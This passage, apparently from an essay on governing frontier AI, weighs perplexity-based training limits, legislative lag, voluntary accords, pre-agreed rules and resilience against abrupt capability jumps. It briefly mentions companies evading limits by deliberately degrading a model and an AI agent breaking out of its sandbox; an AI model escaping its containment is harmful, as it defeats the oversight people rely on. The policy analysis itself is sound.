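$$\text{perplexity}=(p_1p_2\cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the probabilities multiply to 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

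Perplexity is useful for planning because it usually falls smoothly as developers use more computation. A company can therefore predict, before a training run, roughly what perplexity the new model will reach and whether that will cross a limit. Tests of particular skills rarely allow such predictions. Perplexity also has no ceiling like the one that has spoiled METR's task suite, because no model will ever predict text perfectly.

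But a measure that improves smoothly can hide an ability that appears abruptly. Lourie and colleagues found that how well a model predicts text is an unreliable guide to how well it performs particular tasks. Two models on either side of a perplexity limit might be almost equally dangerous, and a model well short of the limit might already have a dangerous skill.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems to me the most serious, because the clearest acceleration so far has come from reasoning models, which depend on reinforcement learning. A company that had reached a perplexity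 limit could continue this training and make its model far more capable without exceeding the limit. It could even deliberately make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Kaplan's employer competes with OpenAI, and each company may prefer a measure that makes its own models look less capable, but that does not make the objections wrong. A limit could combine perplexity with an index of tested abilities, requiring a company to stop when it reached either threshold. This would make the limit harder to evade, but it would again rely on tests that become less useful over time.

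### The pace of law

Legislation can lag behind AI progress. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed some of those duties to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every four months, they will be about eight times as long as in December 2026 when the first duties apply, and 32 times as long when the second do. This comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the Act covers the most powerful general models in separate provisions, and hiring software needs care however fast time horizons grow.

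The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is much quicker. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing, or about one doubling of the time horizon. But the commitments are voluntary, and the deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards that could guide them.

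Some proposals for slowing frontier AI development have not yet been drafted as legislation. In October, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the company had left such ideas out of a draft bill because they were so new that it was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation and considers the draft itself a bad sign, because circulating a bill shows what a company would settle for.

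Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking. They estimate that if returns to research stayed at their central values after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

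Governments cannot activate any safety plan unless they know what is happening inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want standard reports on how much research AI carries out, how fast algorithms improve and how companies decide to widen internal use. Existing reporting rules either do not cover internal research adequately or do not specify which indicators to report. The proposal seems sensible even if one doubts that an explosion is coming, because reporting is a small burden compared with a pause. Yet a legal trigger can have the same weakness as Anthropic's threshold. If the indicator takes four months to measure and the company disputes the cause, the law will take effect late, however carefully legislators drafted it.

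### Rules agreed before a jump

Agreement may also be easier before a jump than after one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company loses the most by developing AI safely when being first brings a large advantage. The first company can secure customers and scarce talent before its rivals. This advantage would be especially large if AI abilities jumped, although it can exist without a jump.

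"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that help companies to cooperate: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains from cheating and large shared losses if everyone cheats. A possible jump in progress increases both the losses from cooperating alone and the gains from cheating, because a company that keeps testing could lose the market to a rival that cheats and leaps ahead.

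The possibility of a jump is a reason to set rules in advance. Before a jump, no company knows whether it will win, so each has some reason to accept limits on whoever does. Afterwards, the leader stands to lose a fortune by accepting them. A rule already in force, with penalties and outside inspection, does not need the leader's consent.

Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario and raise the main objections to it themselves. Companies that arrive second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which sometimes outweighs the benefit of being first. A company with a large lead also has less reason to give up safety for speed. A company that makes a jump might therefore have room to be careful, much as Anthropic had room to restrict Mythos Preview, though such a lead can disappear within weeks.

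### The case against planning for jumps

Wide margins and standing rules also have drawbacks. If each quarterly test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a company would have a 46% chance of at least one in three years. If every alarm stopped training for six months while rivals advanced at 29 points a year, a single false alarm would put the company more than 14 points behind. After that, its managers would probably find a way to ignore the next alarm.

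How much a false alarm matters depends heavily on what it triggers. An alarm that stops all training has to be very reliable, but one that only starts work on a safeguard can be wrong fairly often, because the safeguard will probably be useful later anyway. A sensible plan therefore uses wide margins for preparation that takes few resources and narrower ones for a halt.

Early preparation can also target the wrong risks. Shah and colleagues defer work on some risks because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how an ability will arise. For example, a team that spent 2022 preparing for dangerous chatbots might have built good filters for harmful answers but little to contain an agent that breaks out of its sandbox. Shah and colleagues also value gradual release because users are likely to discover abilities that the developer missed.

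That argument works as long as the first failures are small. A faulty shopping agent, for example, annoys a few customers and the developer corrects it. The argument works less well for an ability that does serious harm the first time someone uses it. A jump makes such a first use more likely, because there was no slightly weaker model whose smaller failures could have served as a warning.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source, over rules that help only if one forecast is right. They would rather strengthen defences in areas that could be attacked, such as software, hospitals and public health, than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which could create a single point of failure. Secure software helps whether AI jumps next month or improves steadily for twenty years, and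 it also protects against human attackers.

This is a strong argument about how to spend money under uncertainty, and it is compatible with halt systems and better reporting. The drawback of relying on resilience alone is that it takes longer to build than almost any safeguard inside a company. Even defenders with early access to Mythos Preview could not repair flaws as fast as it found them. In the margin formula, $b$ is measured in years for a national programme of software repair or vaccine production. At 29 points a year, a two-year programme needs a margin of 58 points before allowing for any jump, so those who prefer resilience have to start earlier than anyone else.
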